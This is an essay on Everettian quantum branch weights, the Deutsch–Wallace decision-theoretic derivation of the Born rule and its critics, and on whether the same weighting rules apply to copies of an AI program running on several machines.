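# Everettian branch weight as a model for weighting copies of an agent

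## Branches, copies and the question of how to weight them

The many-worlds or Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that when a measurement has several possible outcomes, each occurs in its own world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett. On this view, an agent who makes a measurement has several successors, each of whom sees a single result. In ordinary quantum mechanics, some results are more likely than others, but if they all occur, it is unclear what "more likely" could mean, or why an agent should give one successor more weight than another. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational agent must weight its successors by branch weight, a quantity already in the physics, and that counting them equally is a mistake.

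An agent can also have several successors without quantum mechanics. If the agent is a computer program, someone can run it on two machines at once, and it then has more than one future. It is much less clear whether Deutsch and Wallace's reasoning applies to these copies.

### Amplitude, branch weight and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a quantum state. Take the spin of an electron, a property for which any measurement along a chosen direction gives one of two results, up or down. The electron's state might be

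√(2/3) |up⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩.

Here |up⟩ is a state in which the measurement is certain to have the result up, and |down⟩ is one in which it is certain to have the result down. The numbers in front of them are amplitudes. In general an amplitude is a complex number, with a size and an angle, but the two amplitudes here are ordinary positive numbers. The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their sizes, which gives 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. An experimenter who measures three thousand electrons in this state should expect about two thousand up results.

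Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains why the amplitudes can't be read as mere ignorance about whether the electron is really up or really down. When atoms fly at a barrier with two slits, the amplitude for reaching a given point on the far side is a + b, the sum of the amplitudes for the two routes. The probability is |a + b|², which generally differs from |a|² + |b|². At some points the two contributions cancel, and atoms hardly ever arrive there. Atoms that simply took one route or the other could not produce this pattern, called interference. After rejecting several alternatives, Wallace concludes that the quantum state, including all its components, describes physical reality.

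Now suppose that Alice measures the electron. Had it been definitely up, her device would have read up and she would have seen up, and likewise for down. The Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change over time, acts on each component of a sum separately. So the measurement leads to

√(2/3) |up; device reads up; Alice sees up⟩ + √(1/3) |down; device reads down; Alice sees down⟩.

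Many textbooks add a rule at this point that makes one of the two components disappear. Everettians leave that rule out. Each component contains an Alice with an ordinary experience of seeing either up or down, not a blur of both. Meanwhile, air, light and nearby objects pick up different traces of the result in each component, until the two no longer interfere noticeably. This process is called decoherence. From then on, each component behaves like a separate classical world and is called a branch.

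The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, so Alice's two branches have weights 2/3 and 1/3. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, gives the probability of X for an observer already on a branch as w_X/w₀, where w₀ is the weight of that branch and w_X is the total weight of the later branches on which X happens. If the Alice who saw up then measures another electron with equal amplitudes for its two results, each new branch has weight 1/3. This is half the weight of the branch she was on, so each result has probability 1/2 for her.

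Branch counting would instead ignore the amplitudes in the original measurement and give the up branch and the down branch 1/2 each. Everyone agrees that branch weights exist in the mathematics and obey the arithmetic of probability. As Wallace says, the dispute is over why this particular physical quantity should play the role of probability at all.

### Several runs of one program

The plainest example of classical copies comes from an online post, *consciousness based on information or computation?* (Dai, 1999), which imagines two computers independently running identical AI programs with the same inputs. Dai assumed that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, and held that the pair should then contribute twice as much conscious experience as one machine. Both runs are classical copies, meaning separate physical runs of the agent's computation within the same branch.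 A technician could compare the two machines' outputs or unplug one of them, but no one can do this with two branches after decoherence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, opens with an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and asks whether these are one agent or seventeen. It also points out that a copy of such a system may contain only the trained parameters, or also its instructions, or even the whole conversation so far. The clearest case here is a copy of the program's complete state, including its memories, because at first nothing in the experience of either copy could reveal which one it is. The two may later diverge as they receive different inputs.

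Even when copies are exact, people disagree about how many minds there are. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers with identical artificial surroundings, would be two conscious beings or one.

In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2009) describes a version of many-worlds that runs on classical computers. A simulated universe contains a red button and a paper tape. When an inhabitant presses the button, the simulators delete that universe and start N new ones in the same state, except that each has a different number at the end of its tape. The inhabitants remember everything up to the press, know about the arrangement, and like to bet on the next number. This branching has no quantum features, so it is a good way to check whether an argument about branches needs them.

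### Dividing benefits and locating oneself

An agent with several successors needs weights partly because its choices affect them differently. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2015) describes a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if the result is down. Suppose Alice can take it before she measures the electron above. If she knows the quantum state perfectly, she knows the bet will leave one successor $30 richer and the other $20 poorer. She has nothing left to find out, but she still has to decide whether to take it. By branch weight the bet is worth (1/3 × $30) − (2/3 × $20), a loss of about $3.33. By branch counting it is worth (1/2 × $30) − (1/2 × $20), a gain of $5.

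A bet of this sort is a decision about who gets what, and Kent describes the bets in the button universe the same way, as moving resources among one's successors. Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, bases a reading of quantum probability on this idea. On that reading, the weights are the degrees to which a rational agent cares about each of its future branches, and the account doesn't require any uncertainty. An agent could try to do without weights, for example by considering only its worst-off successor, but anyone who wants to weigh one successor's gain against another's loss needs some rate of exchange.

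A sceptic might object that Alice has no stake in the winnings because they go to mere copies. Wallace answers that people who act prudently in ordinary life are also acting for a later self, connected to the present one only by causal and structural relations, and that each successor on a branch has the same relations to Alice. This answer does not depend on quantum mechanics, so it seems to apply equally well to a program and its classical successors.

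Weights can also help an agent judge which successor she is. After the device has recorded the result, but before Alice looks, there is a version of her on each branch, and the versions have the same experiences. Neither could tell which branch she is on even if she knew the complete quantum state, because that state contains them both. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. Sebens and Carroll think that nearly every measurement produces it, if only briefly, since decoherence in a realistic room-temperature apparatus takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) likewise places the uncertainty in the observer's position. All the records exist somewhere in the universal state, but it is uncertain which of them will be local to a future observer.

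The standard classical example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil, on his moon base, receives a message that philosophers on Earth have built an exact replica of the base with an exact duplicate of him inside. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should then assign probability one half to being on the moon, because someone who knows he has duplicates with identical experiences should think himself equally likely to be the original or any one of the duplicates.

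The weights used to divide benefits among copies can differ from the probabilities a copy should assign to being each of them. The two are easy to confuse because both sets of numbers add up to one. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes a sleeper who is replaced by five copies of different body mass. The copies are numbered, and on waking, before learning anything about her mass, each must bet on her number. If the goal is to maximize the five copies' total winnings, they should bet as if each were equally likely to be any one of them. If the goal instead takes account of mass, they should bet as if the heavier copies were likelier. Their evidence about who they are is the same in both cases, so their bets alone cannot show what they ought to believe.

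The reverse gap appears in a puzzle from *When to take one box, when to take two*, where a predictor forecasts a person's decision by simulating their thoughts. Someone making the decision cannot tell whether they are the flesh-and-blood person or the simulation. Even if they settle on even odds, they still have to work out what they want if they are the simulation, which will probably stop running soon after the decision.

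Sebens and Carroll try to connect the two uses. They suggest that Alice should bet beforehand the way all her successors will wish she had, once the measurement is over but none of them has seen the result. They admit that this step needs a principle they have not established, and that it works only if each successor cares solely about what happens on her own branch. So in both the quantum and the classical case, it takes an argument to show that the two sets of weights agree.

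### The two-step case

The weighting and counting rules both give one half to each side of a single even split. In the simplest case where they differ, an agent splits in two, and then one of the two successors splits again.

In the quantum form, which Sebens and Carroll call Once-or-Twice, Alice's electron starts with an amplitude of 1/√2 for each result. On the branch where the result is up, and only there, the apparatus goes on to measure another particle, again with equal amplitudes. On the down branch nothing further happens. Call the successor on the down branch A, and the two on the up branch B1 and B2. (The example assumes that each measurement makes exactly two branches, an idealisation that real measurements may not support.)

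In the classical version, a technician saves the complete state of a running program, shuts it down, and restarts it on two computers as A and B, so neither run has a better claim to be the original. Later the technician does the same to B, producing B1 and B2 on two machines while A keeps running. The branching structure is the same as before, but the three resulting programs run on computers in one room.

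| Final successor | Amplitude (quantum form only) | Share by weight | Share by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/√2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both rules have awkward consequences. Under counting, A's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 at the second step, although nothing has happened to A. Weighting avoids this, but applying its weights to the computers makes A count for twice as much as B1, even when both are running the same program on the same model of machine.

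The difference affects decisions. If the $20 bet now pays out to A, it is worth a gain of $5 by weight and a loss of about $3.33 by counting, the reverse of the verdicts for the single electron. Sebens and Carroll also use the case to make a point about goals. If every successor cares about the average wealth of them all, the bet looks good after the first split, when that average is up by $5, but bad after the second, when there are two losers to one winner and the average is down by about $3.33. This happens even if each successor always gives the Born-rule answer when asked which branch she is on.

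### What classical copies would need to have

In the quantum version, the numbers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 come from physical amplitudes, which exist whether or not anyone bets on them. The total weight stays the same however often the branches divide. Araújo (2018), in *Probability in two deterministic universes*, adds that branching increases neither the number of particles nor the energy. Three computers, by contrast, need more hardware and electricity than one, and anyone can count them, but nothing about them obviously corresponds to an amplitude.

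Someone could write 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the cases, but a number can belong to a successor without mattering to any decision. Kent illustrates this with three versions of the button universe. In the first, the successor universes have no weights, which is not the same as having equal weights. In the second, the simulators write a number somewhere inconspicuous in each successor on a whim, and it has no effect on anything. In the third, they run several successors for each outcome, in proportion to a set of numbers, and an inhabitant might reasonably take those numbers into account when betting, although the weights still only count copies.

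The central question is which features of quantum branching the argument for weights depends on, and whether classical copies have them. There are four views on how to weight copies. The first is that copying divides an agent's weight among its copies, just as branching does, so the three computers get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The second weights branches but counts copies equally, so each computer gets 1/3. The third ties weight to the physical extent of the computation, so a run on bulkier or more redundant hardware might count for more. *Quantity of experience*, which argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, also allows for fractions of an experience when the hardware is unreliable or only partly duplicated. The fourth is that identical copies add nothing, so as long as A, B1 and B2 are running in exactly the same way, the agent has one successor that exists in three places.

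## The Deutsch–Wallace argument for weighting branches

Branch weights are part of quantum mechanics, but the mathematics alone gives no reason to bet according to them. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) tried to derive a reason without assuming any probabilities, using quantum mechanics without the Born rule and the part of decision theory that does not mention chance. Wallace later rebuilt the argument as a formal proof (preprint 2009, published 2010).

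### Deutsch's game

Deutsch imagines a player who knows a system's quantum state and receives a payoff equal to the number a measurement produces. The payoffs are in units of utility, a measure of how much the player values something. The value of the game is the guaranteed payoff the player would accept in its place.

Deutsch makes three assumptions about these values. Payoffs add up, so receiving 3 and then 4 is as good as receiving 7. Replacing part of a game with another game of equal value does not change the value of the whole game. And if a game is worth V to the player, it is worth −V to the banker who pays out.

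Suppose a game has payoffs 10 and 4, with equal amplitudes for the two results, and let V be its value to the player. Subtracting 14 from each payoff gives a new game worth V − 14, with payoffs −4 and −10. These are the banker's payoffs in the original game, again with equal amplitudes, so the new game is worth −V. Therefore V − 14 = −V, and V is 7. The player values the game as if each result had probability one half, although we used no probabilities to derive this.

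Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation contained hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace identifies one tacit premise, called measurement neutrality: the player doesn't care how an experimenter carries out a measurement, as long as the state, the measured quantity and the payoffs stay the same. This premise is substantive, because two ways of measuring the same quantity might produce different numbers of branches, and someone who counts branches would then have a reason to care which one the experimenter used. In his formal version, Wallace derives measurement neutrality from the axioms instead of assuming it.

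### Wallace's axioms

Wallace's agent, again called Alice, knows that the Everett interpretation is true and knows the quantum state of her branch. Preparing a system, measuring it and paying out a prize are all physical processes, so each of her options is a transformation of that state. Wallace calls these options acts, and the proof is about how Alice ranks them.

The argument also uses two coarser descriptions of the state. A macrostate is a condition such as "the device reads up", without the microscopic details. A reward groups all the macrostates between which Alice is indifferent. For example, someone who receives a million dollars probably doesn't mind what colour the cheque is.

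Four of the axioms, the richness axioms, concern which acts are available.

| Richness axiom | What it requires | Wallace's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | Alice can always choose an act that gives a particular reward to all her successors. | It is always possible to hand people envelopes of cash. |
| Branching availability | For any positive numbers that add up to one, she can choose an act that divides her branch's weight in those shares. | Experimenters can prepare quantum systems in arbitrary states. |
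| Erasure | If two states contain the same reward, there are acts that turn both into exactly the same state. | She can throw the apparatus away without recording the result. She can't control exactly which erasure she performs, so if any is available, all are. |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all sufficiently similar acts. | No physical agent can act with infinite precision. |

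The other six are rationality axioms, which constrain Alice's preferences. Ordering requires her to rank acts consistently, so if she prefers one act to a second, and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. Wallace defends this rule by arguing that, outside a few artificial cases, nobody could form and act on preferences that broke it.

Diachronic consistency concerns plans. Suppose that Alice performs an act and each of her successors then has a choice to make. If every successor would prefer one option to another, Alice must also prefer the plan on which they take it. People do sometimes break this rule, as when someone asks a friend to stop them ordering a third glass of wine. But Wallace points out that such conflicts are exceptions, and that carrying out any plan depends on one's later selves mostly cooperating. An Everettian agent branches at least trillions of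 times a second, so if she were at odds with her successors at every branching, she could not act at all. (Wallace accepts that a conflict with a one-off duplicate need not be irrational.)

According to microstate indifference, Alice doesn't care which exact quantum state she ends up in within a given macrostate. This is nearly true by definition, because if she did care, the macrostates would be too coarse. She also has no practical control over such details.

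Branching indifference is more contentious. It requires Alice not to care whether a branching happens if it leaves every successor's reward unchanged. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) admits that this is "far from obvious", because wanting as many successors as possible does not seem unreasonable. The paper is unpublished, and Wallace warns readers not to assume he still agrees with it. It gives two practical arguments against wanting more successors. Alice would have to keep track of every radioactive decay and similar event around her, even though none had any detectable effect on her. She could also never settle what a choice was worth, because she would need to know how much branching it would cause over the whole lifetime of the universe. Wallace compares this preference to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body, which could never guide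 anyone's behaviour.

These arguments show that Alice could not act on a preference about branching in a universe that branches constantly, but they leave open whether the preference would be a mistake if she could. Wallace's later, stronger defence is that there is no definite number of branches for her to care about.

State supervenience is the axiom that preferences between acts depend only on the physical states the acts produce. If two pairs of acts lead to the same pair of final states, Alice must rank both pairs the same way. She might object that she also cares how a state came about. Wallace replies that this is like caring about branching, only spread over time, because below a certain level of detail there is no fact about exactly when each split happened. The axiom also excludes an agent who applies the Born rule to an invented quantum state, since such an agent could assign two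 different values to the same real outcome.

Finally, solution continuity requires any strict preference between acts to survive sufficiently small changes to them, again because no physical agent can draw infinitely fine distinctions.

### The proof

Suppose that an electron has equal amplitudes for up and down, and that Alice can bet on either result for the same prize. Betting on up leads to

√(1/2) |up; prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down; no prize⟩,

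and betting on down leads to

√(1/2) |up; no prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down; prize⟩.

These are different states. But each successor could now erase the result of the measurement, so that the only thing left to distinguish the branches is who has the prize. Whichever bet Alice made, the final state would then be

√(1/2) |blank; prize⟩ + √(1/2) |blank′; no prize⟩.

The rest of the argument takes four steps:

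1. Erasing the result changes nobody's reward, so by branching indifference each successor is indifferent to it. (The axiom is necessary because the erasure might itself cause some branching.)
2. By diachronic consistency, Alice is therefore indifferent between each bet on its own and the same bet followed by erasure.
3. The two bets followed by erasure produce the same state, so by state supervenience she is indifferent between them.
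4. By ordering, she is indifferent between the two original bets.

If the amplitudes had different sizes, the final states would differ and step 3 would fail. A difference in the amplitudes' angles doesn't matter, because erasure can remove it too.

Wallace sees this as an old idea about symmetry that works better with many worlds than with one. People judge the faces of a die equally likely because the die is symmetric. But only one face comes up when a die is thrown, so something about the throw must have broken the symmetry. When Alice measures the electron, both results occur, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

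This step does not depend on quantum mechanics. The 2005 paper applies it to an imaginary universe that splits in two exactly once and has no amplitudes. A particle decays in one branch and not in the other. An agent can bet $1,000 on either outcome, and within a millisecond the payment process erases every trace of which outcome occurred and which bet the agent placed. The two bets therefore lead to identical universes, so the agent should be indifferent between them and give each branch a weight of one half. Amplitudes matter when the weights are unequal.

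Take the electron from the earlier example, with weight 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, and a prize for up:

√(2/3) |up; prize⟩ + √(1/3) |down; no prize⟩.

Compare this with a measurement that has three equally weighted results, two of which bring the prize:

√(1/3) |1; prize⟩ + √(1/3) |2; prize⟩ + √(1/3) |3; no prize⟩.

In the first case, the successor who sees up could measure another particle with equal amplitudes for its two results, keeping the prize either way. Her branch would then split into two, each with amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). There would now be three branches of equal weight, two of them with the prize, as in the second case. This successor is indifferent to the extra measurement, so Alice is too. Once the remaining differences are erased, the same four steps show that Alice must value the two cases equally.

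By this method Wallace proves that any two acts are equally good if they give each reward the same total weight. He then shows that putting more weight on a better reward is always preferable. Suppose Alice didn't care what happened on some branch of positive weight. Then, for some large enough number N, she wouldn't care about any branch of weight 1/N either. But she could divide her future into N such branches, and if she cared about none of them, she couldn't prefer any reward to another. So if she does prefer some rewards to others, she must care about every branch of positive weight, and moving a branch from a worse reward to a better one is always an improvement.

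It remains to put numbers on the rewards. Give a good reward utility 1 and a worse one utility 0. For any reward in between, there is some weight at which Alice is indifferent between having it for certain and having the good reward with that weight and the worse one otherwise. That weight is its utility. If she is indifferent between an intermediate reward with weight 1/2 and the good reward with weight 0.3, for instance, the intermediate reward has utility 0.6. By replacing every intermediate reward with the equivalent gamble, Wallace reduces each act to a choice of how much weight goes to the good reward. The result, which also extends to rewards outside this range, is that Alice must choose the act with the highest expected utility,

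EU(act) = Σ W(r) u(r),

where the sum runs over all the rewards r, u(r) is the utility of a reward, and W(r) is the total weight of the branches on which she receives it.

### Why branch counting breaks the axioms

Wallace uses a case much like the two-step case to show a problem with branch counting. Alice measures an electron and receives a reward of utility r if the result is up. The arrangement is worth r/2 under branch counting. If the successor with the reward then makes another two-outcome measurement, two of the three branches contain the reward, so the arrangement is worth 2r/3, even though the second measurement affects nobody's reward.

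Branching indifference implies that the successor who has the reward is indifferent to the extra measurement, and diachronic consistency then requires Alice to be indifferent too. But if she counts branches, she should be willing to give up as much as r/6 in utility to ensure the measurement happens. If she arranged for the winner to split into 99 branches, she would value the bet at 0.99r, even though no one would get a larger reward. Weighting avoids this because an extra split never changes the total weight of the branches with the reward.

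A defender of branch counting could give up branching indifference, an axiom that Dizadji-Bahmani (2015) challenges in defence of counting. The argument then depends on whether there is a definite number of branches to count. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* cites Khawaja's 2026 proposal to tie the count to observations as a recent attempt to deal with this problem.

### Weights as degrees of care

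The theorem settles how Alice should bet but leaves open what the weights are. Brown and Ben Porath, in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, note that Deutsch and Wallace disagree about this. For Deutsch, probability is only a feature of how rational agents choose. Wallace thinks branch weights are objective probabilities because they guide rational choice as objective probabilities should. Brown and Ben Porath doubt that this explains why objective probabilities should guide choice. In their view, Wallace assumes that principle and then shows that branch weights can fill the role it describes.

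Greaves reads the weights as degrees of care and rejects an alternative reading, on which they measure Alice's uncertainty about what she will see. If a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological connections between earlier and later stages, then there is no further fact about which successor will be Alice for her to be uncertain about. Greaves argues that decision theory still applies, because the reasons people ordinarily have to care about their one future are also reasons for Alice to care about all of hers.

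Reading the weights as degrees of care makes the argument's assumptions harder to justify. Wallace's 2005 paper observes that branching indifference is compulsory on the uncertainty reading, because Alice is choosing between two acts that are both certain to bring her the same reward. If she is dividing her concern among several real people, it is much less obvious that their number should not matter. Greaves likewise thinks that measurement neutrality loses its justification without uncertainty. She concludes that Everettians should accept the Born rule as something close to a basic principle of rational action. The theorem then shows that the principle is coherent, but it won't persuade someone who rejects it.

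The caring reading also makes the comparison with copying natural. Greaves connects Alice's situation with the cases of personal fission that philosophers such as Derek Parfit discuss, in which one person divides into two. Some philosophers decline to say how a person should act in such a case because it is technologically impossible. An Everettian can't give that reason, and neither can a program that someone is about to run on two machines, so both have to decide how much to care about each successor.

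### Fairness among successors

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, agrees that caring is a better basis for the argument than uncertainty. Ordinary decision theory covers whatever an agent has preferences about, which need not be the agent's own experiences. A parent, for example, can bet with a child's happiness in mind. We can even imagine creatures so short-lived that they make every decision for the sake of a future they will not see, as people do on their deathbeds.

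However, Price thinks this undermines the theorem. Only one outcome of an ordinary bet happens, but when Alice bets, her winning and losing successors are both real, and she can have preferences about how they fare relative to each other. Classical decision theory has no counterpart to this, so Price sees no reason why a rational Everettian must maximize a weighted average.

In one version of this objection, Alice treats her successors as a just ruler would treat subjects, and refuses to let one of them suffer for the great benefit of the others. Wallace replies that she can do most of this within the theorem by assigning a very low utility to suffering. However, she can't refuse every risk of suffering, however small its weight. Suppose Alice prefers a feast to a snack, but would rather have a snack on every branch than a feast on nearly all of them and torture on one, no matter how little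 weight that one has. This violates continuity, which requires that a branch of small enough weight make no difference to her preference for the feast. Wallace adds that classical decision theory has the same problem if some outcomes are infinitely bad, and that one could extend the theorem to allow for them.

That seems a good answer to worries about how badly any one successor fares, but a weaker answer to worries about inequality itself. Alice might want her luckier successor to turn down an extra $10 because the other successor can't have it. If the luckier one cares only about her own branch, she will take the money. Wallace would have to appeal to diachronic consistency here, and an egalitarian might reply that we should expect conflicts of interest among several real people.

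Adam Elga's example of a student raises a similar issue. The student prefers physics to history, but would most like to have some successors who study each. Wallace asks what would stop the successors assigned to history from switching to physics. If they would switch, the student's plan violates diachronic consistency. If they would not, then being assigned to history by a process that also assigns others to physics is a different and better reward than simply studying history, and the theorem can accommodate it.

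### Past evidence

In *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, Jansson argues that state supervenience is not a requirement of rationality unless one already assumes something about probability. The axiom covers agents who start in different states but whose acts would have the same results. Jansson thinks it can be rational for these agents to choose differently, because their starting states may contain different records of past experiments.

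Jansson first gives a case with a single world. Cyra has seen a coin land heads 900 times out of 1,000, always after the same physical set-up, and bets on heads. If she had seen 900 tails from the same set-up, she would have bet on tails. She knows that the set-up determines the chance of heads, so she knows that at least one of these preferences would be mistaken. But she doesn't know the chance, so it is rational for her bet to depend on what she has seen.

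The Everettian counterpart is Everley, who measures 1,000 particles with equal amplitudes for + and −. She is on a low-weight branch where + has come up 900 times, and she expects + next time with confidence 0.9. Jansson argues that the theorem's defenders can't criticize her by comparing her to someone who sees a long run of heads from a coin known to be fair, and who should still give heads probability one half on the next toss. Knowing that the coin is fair means knowing the chances. Everley knows the branch weights, but the theorem is supposed to establish that they play the role of chances, so the comparison assumes what the theorem is meant to prove.

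This is a serious problem for the general axiom, but the equal-amplitude step needs only a weaker rule. The step compares two acts open to one agent in one starting state, so it requires only that she not prefer one act to the other if she knows that both lead to exactly the same final state. Everley breaks even this rule. If her successors erase the result, a bet on + and a bet on − end in the same state, but she still prefers the bet on +. To have this preference, she would have to care which successor won the prize even after every trace of the difference was gone, whereas Jansson accepts for the sake of argument that she cares only about final states.

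### Whether the theorem is redundant

Another objection, from Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault in 2014, is that the theorem is not useful. Ordinary induction already supports betting by the Born rule on branches where past results fit it, and on other branches induction supports betting differently, so following the theorem there would be a mistake. James Read later suggested that the theorem matters mainly to someone who believes the Everett interpretation but has no statistical evidence about it, though Brown and Ben Porath remark that such a person would be hard to find.

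March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, replies that the theorem is about conditional confidence, meaning how strongly to expect a result if the Everett interpretation is true and the quantum state is ψ. Someone who sees very unusual results can lose confidence in the interpretation or in the assumption that the state is ψ. The conflict with induction arises only for someone who is certain of both from the start, and evidence cannot change the mind of someone who starts out certain, whatever the subject. Jansson's Everley is in this position, since she never doubts the theory or the state.

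As for redundancy, March argues that the theorem makes the Born rule a prediction of the Everett interpretation. Alice might learn by induction to expect up two-thirds of the time, but she can't learn that way whether the interpretation predicts this. Without a link to the frequencies she observes, her results would count neither for nor against the interpretation. She might notice that frequencies have matched branch weights so far, but that would be a brute regularity in past experiments. The link also matters in practice, because if physicists thought that Born-rule statistics supported only one of the competing interpretations, they would probably put more money and effort into developing that one.

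March concedes that the theorem would be redundant if Everettians added the Born rule as a postulate. The reply therefore depends on Everettians wanting an interpretation that adds nothing to the basic quantum formalism.

### The debate in 2026

In *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, Lela (2026) tries to derive the same weights without assumptions about rational preference, by asking which weights could remain stable as records become more detailed. For example, a further measurement might refine the record "up" into "up, then left" and "up, then right". A weight is stable under refinement if the weights of the two detailed records add up to the weight of the original.

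Lela adds two conditions. Records that can split in the same ways must have the same weight, and there must be enough possible ways of splitting them. Together these imply that the weight of a record depends only on the size of its amplitude. Call that size s and the weight g(s). When a record splits into parts with amplitudes of size s₁ and s₂, quantum mechanics requires that s² = s₁² + s₂², so stability means that

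g(√(s₁² + s₂²)) = g(s₁) + g(s₂).

The only non-negative solutions are g(s) = c·s², where c is a constant. If the weights must add up to one, this is the Born rule. The alternatives fail because they change the total weight when a record splits. Suppose a record with an amplitude of 1 splits into two parts, each with an amplitude of 1/√2. Squaring the amplitudes gives a total weight of 1 before and after the split. Counting the records raises the total from 1 to 2, and using the size of the amplitude without squaring it raises the total from 1 to about 1.41.

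Lela's theorem does not explain why an agent should care about a weight with this property. The amplitudes and Lela's two conditions together determine each share. Stability alone does not, since dividing a weight of 1 into 0.9 and 0.1 is as stable as dividing it into two halves.

*Does Probability Require a Single History?* instead postulates the Born rule, which March hoped to avoid doing. It argues that theories in which only one result occurs also have to postulate their probabilities, so Everettians are no worse off for doing the same. It adds that even if the Deutsch–Wallace axioms are correct, a proof that rational agents must use certain weights does not by itself show that those weights are objective probabilities. Adlam and Barandes argued in 2026 that this approach cannot succeed. It would also leave little to apply to copying, because a postulate about squared amplitudes gives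 no weights to copies running on three computers in one room. An argument about what rational agents must prefer might apply to classical copies as well as branches.

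## The view that copying divides an agent's weight among its copies

The simplest way to extend the argument is to treat copying as another kind of branching. On this view an agent starts with a weight of 1. When someone copies it, each copy inherits a share of that weight, and the shares add up to one:

weight of a copy = weight of the agent before copying × the copy's share.

If nothing favours one copy over another, each copy gets an equal share. In the two-step case, A therefore has weight 1/2, and B1 and B2 have weight 1/4 each.

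Suppose that before any copying the program can choose either a reward worth 100 to A or a reward worth 60 to each of B1 and B2. Under inherited weight, the first option is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 and the second is worth 1/4 × 60 + 1/4 × 60 = 30. Under copy counting, they are worth about 33 and 40, which reverses the choice. A program that follows inherited weight therefore needs a good reason for turning down the option that gives more in total, and to more copies.

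### Substitution applied to copies

One possible reason is Deutsch's substitution axiom, which lets an agent replace part of a game with another game of equal value. Araújo shows that if the axiom is a general principle of rationality, it leads to inherited weight even where there are no amplitudes.

In the simplest case, the program is copied once, then copy A receives r and copy B receives s. The copies differ only in their rewards, so swapping the rewards should not change what the game is worth to the program. If the program plays the original and swapped games at once, each copy receives r + s, so the two games together are worth r + s. Each game alone is worth half of that, (r + s)/2.

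Now suppose that instead of receiving s, B is itself about to be copied, and that B1 will receive s₁ and B2 will receive s₂. By the same reasoning, this is worth (s₁ + s₂)/2 to B. Substitution allows us to put that value in place of s, so the whole arrangement is worth

r/2 + s₁/4 + s₂/4.

The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as in the quantum case.

Araújo rejects this result. If B1 and B2 both receive s, the formula gives r/2 + s/2, the same value as if B were never copied. The program would have to be indifferent between having one successor with the reward s and having two. Araújo thinks this is clearly wrong when all the successors are equally real, and that each should get a weight of 1/3. On this view, substitution is valid only where branching leaves the total measure of worlds unchanged.

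The derivation therefore persuades only someone who already thinks that substitution holds for every agent with several successors. Wallace's defence of the related axiom, diachronic consistency, gives limited support for substitution here because it relies on an Everettian agent branching constantly, whereas the program is copied only twice.

### Carrying beliefs through a split

Inherited weight has few if any defenders as a rule about how much an agent should care about its copies. It is mainly the position that the axioms suggest. However, *Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2015) carefully defends a similar rule for beliefs.

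Schwarz imagines that a machine scans and destroys Fred's body while he sleeps. If a fair coin lands heads, the machine recreates him on one moon, and if it lands tails, it recreates him on two. Schwarz argues that before learning where he is, each person who wakes up should give probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails possibilities. The probability of tails was 1/2 beforehand, so the probabilities of the two tails possibilities can't add up to more than that.

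Another of Schwarz's examples has the same structure as the two-step case. A universe contains two planets that have been exact duplicates until now, and Fred thinks he is equally likely to be on either. He knows that the Fred on one of them is about to split in two. Afterwards there are three people with the same evidence, and Schwarz's rule gives probability 1/2 to being the one who did not split and 1/4 to being each of the other two. If Fred counted the three equally, his confidence that he comes from the planet with the split would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although he has learned nothing he did not expect.

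Such shifts can build up. Schwarz also discusses a machine that may or may not duplicate Fred, who comes out on the left or the right. Suppose a broken machine sends him out on either side with equal probability, while a working one sends a copy out on each side. If Fred does not divide his confidence between the copies, each trip doubles the odds that the machine works, whichever side he sees. If the odds start even, they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten trips. If he divides his confidence, they stay even.

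An agent whose confidence shifts predictably can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Araújo reports an example from Sebens and Carroll. After the first split, an agent who doesn't know whether it is A or B accepts a bet that pays A €3 and costs B €3. After B splits into B1 and B2, the agent counts three successors, so it accepts a bet that costs A €4 and pays B1 and B2 €2 each. Each bet looks fair at the time, but every successor ends up €1 poorer. Araújo replies that the agent should have given A a weight of 1/3 from the start if it knew the second split was coming. This defends counting for an agent who can foresee all the copying, but one who can't may still have to revise its weights.

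There is also a betting argument against inherited weight. Suppose Fred accepts a deal before the coin toss that pays $10 on tails and costs $9 on heads. On waking, each successor still gives heads probability 1/2 and accepts a deal that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. The net loss is $1 if the coin lands heads, and $4 if it lands tails, because two successors then take the second deal. Schwarz answers that a group of people can lose money in the same way even though each of them bets sensibly.

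That is a good answer to the question of what each successor should believe, but it is less helpful to a program deciding how to provide for its copies. If the program cares about their total wealth, it wants to avoid the combined loss.

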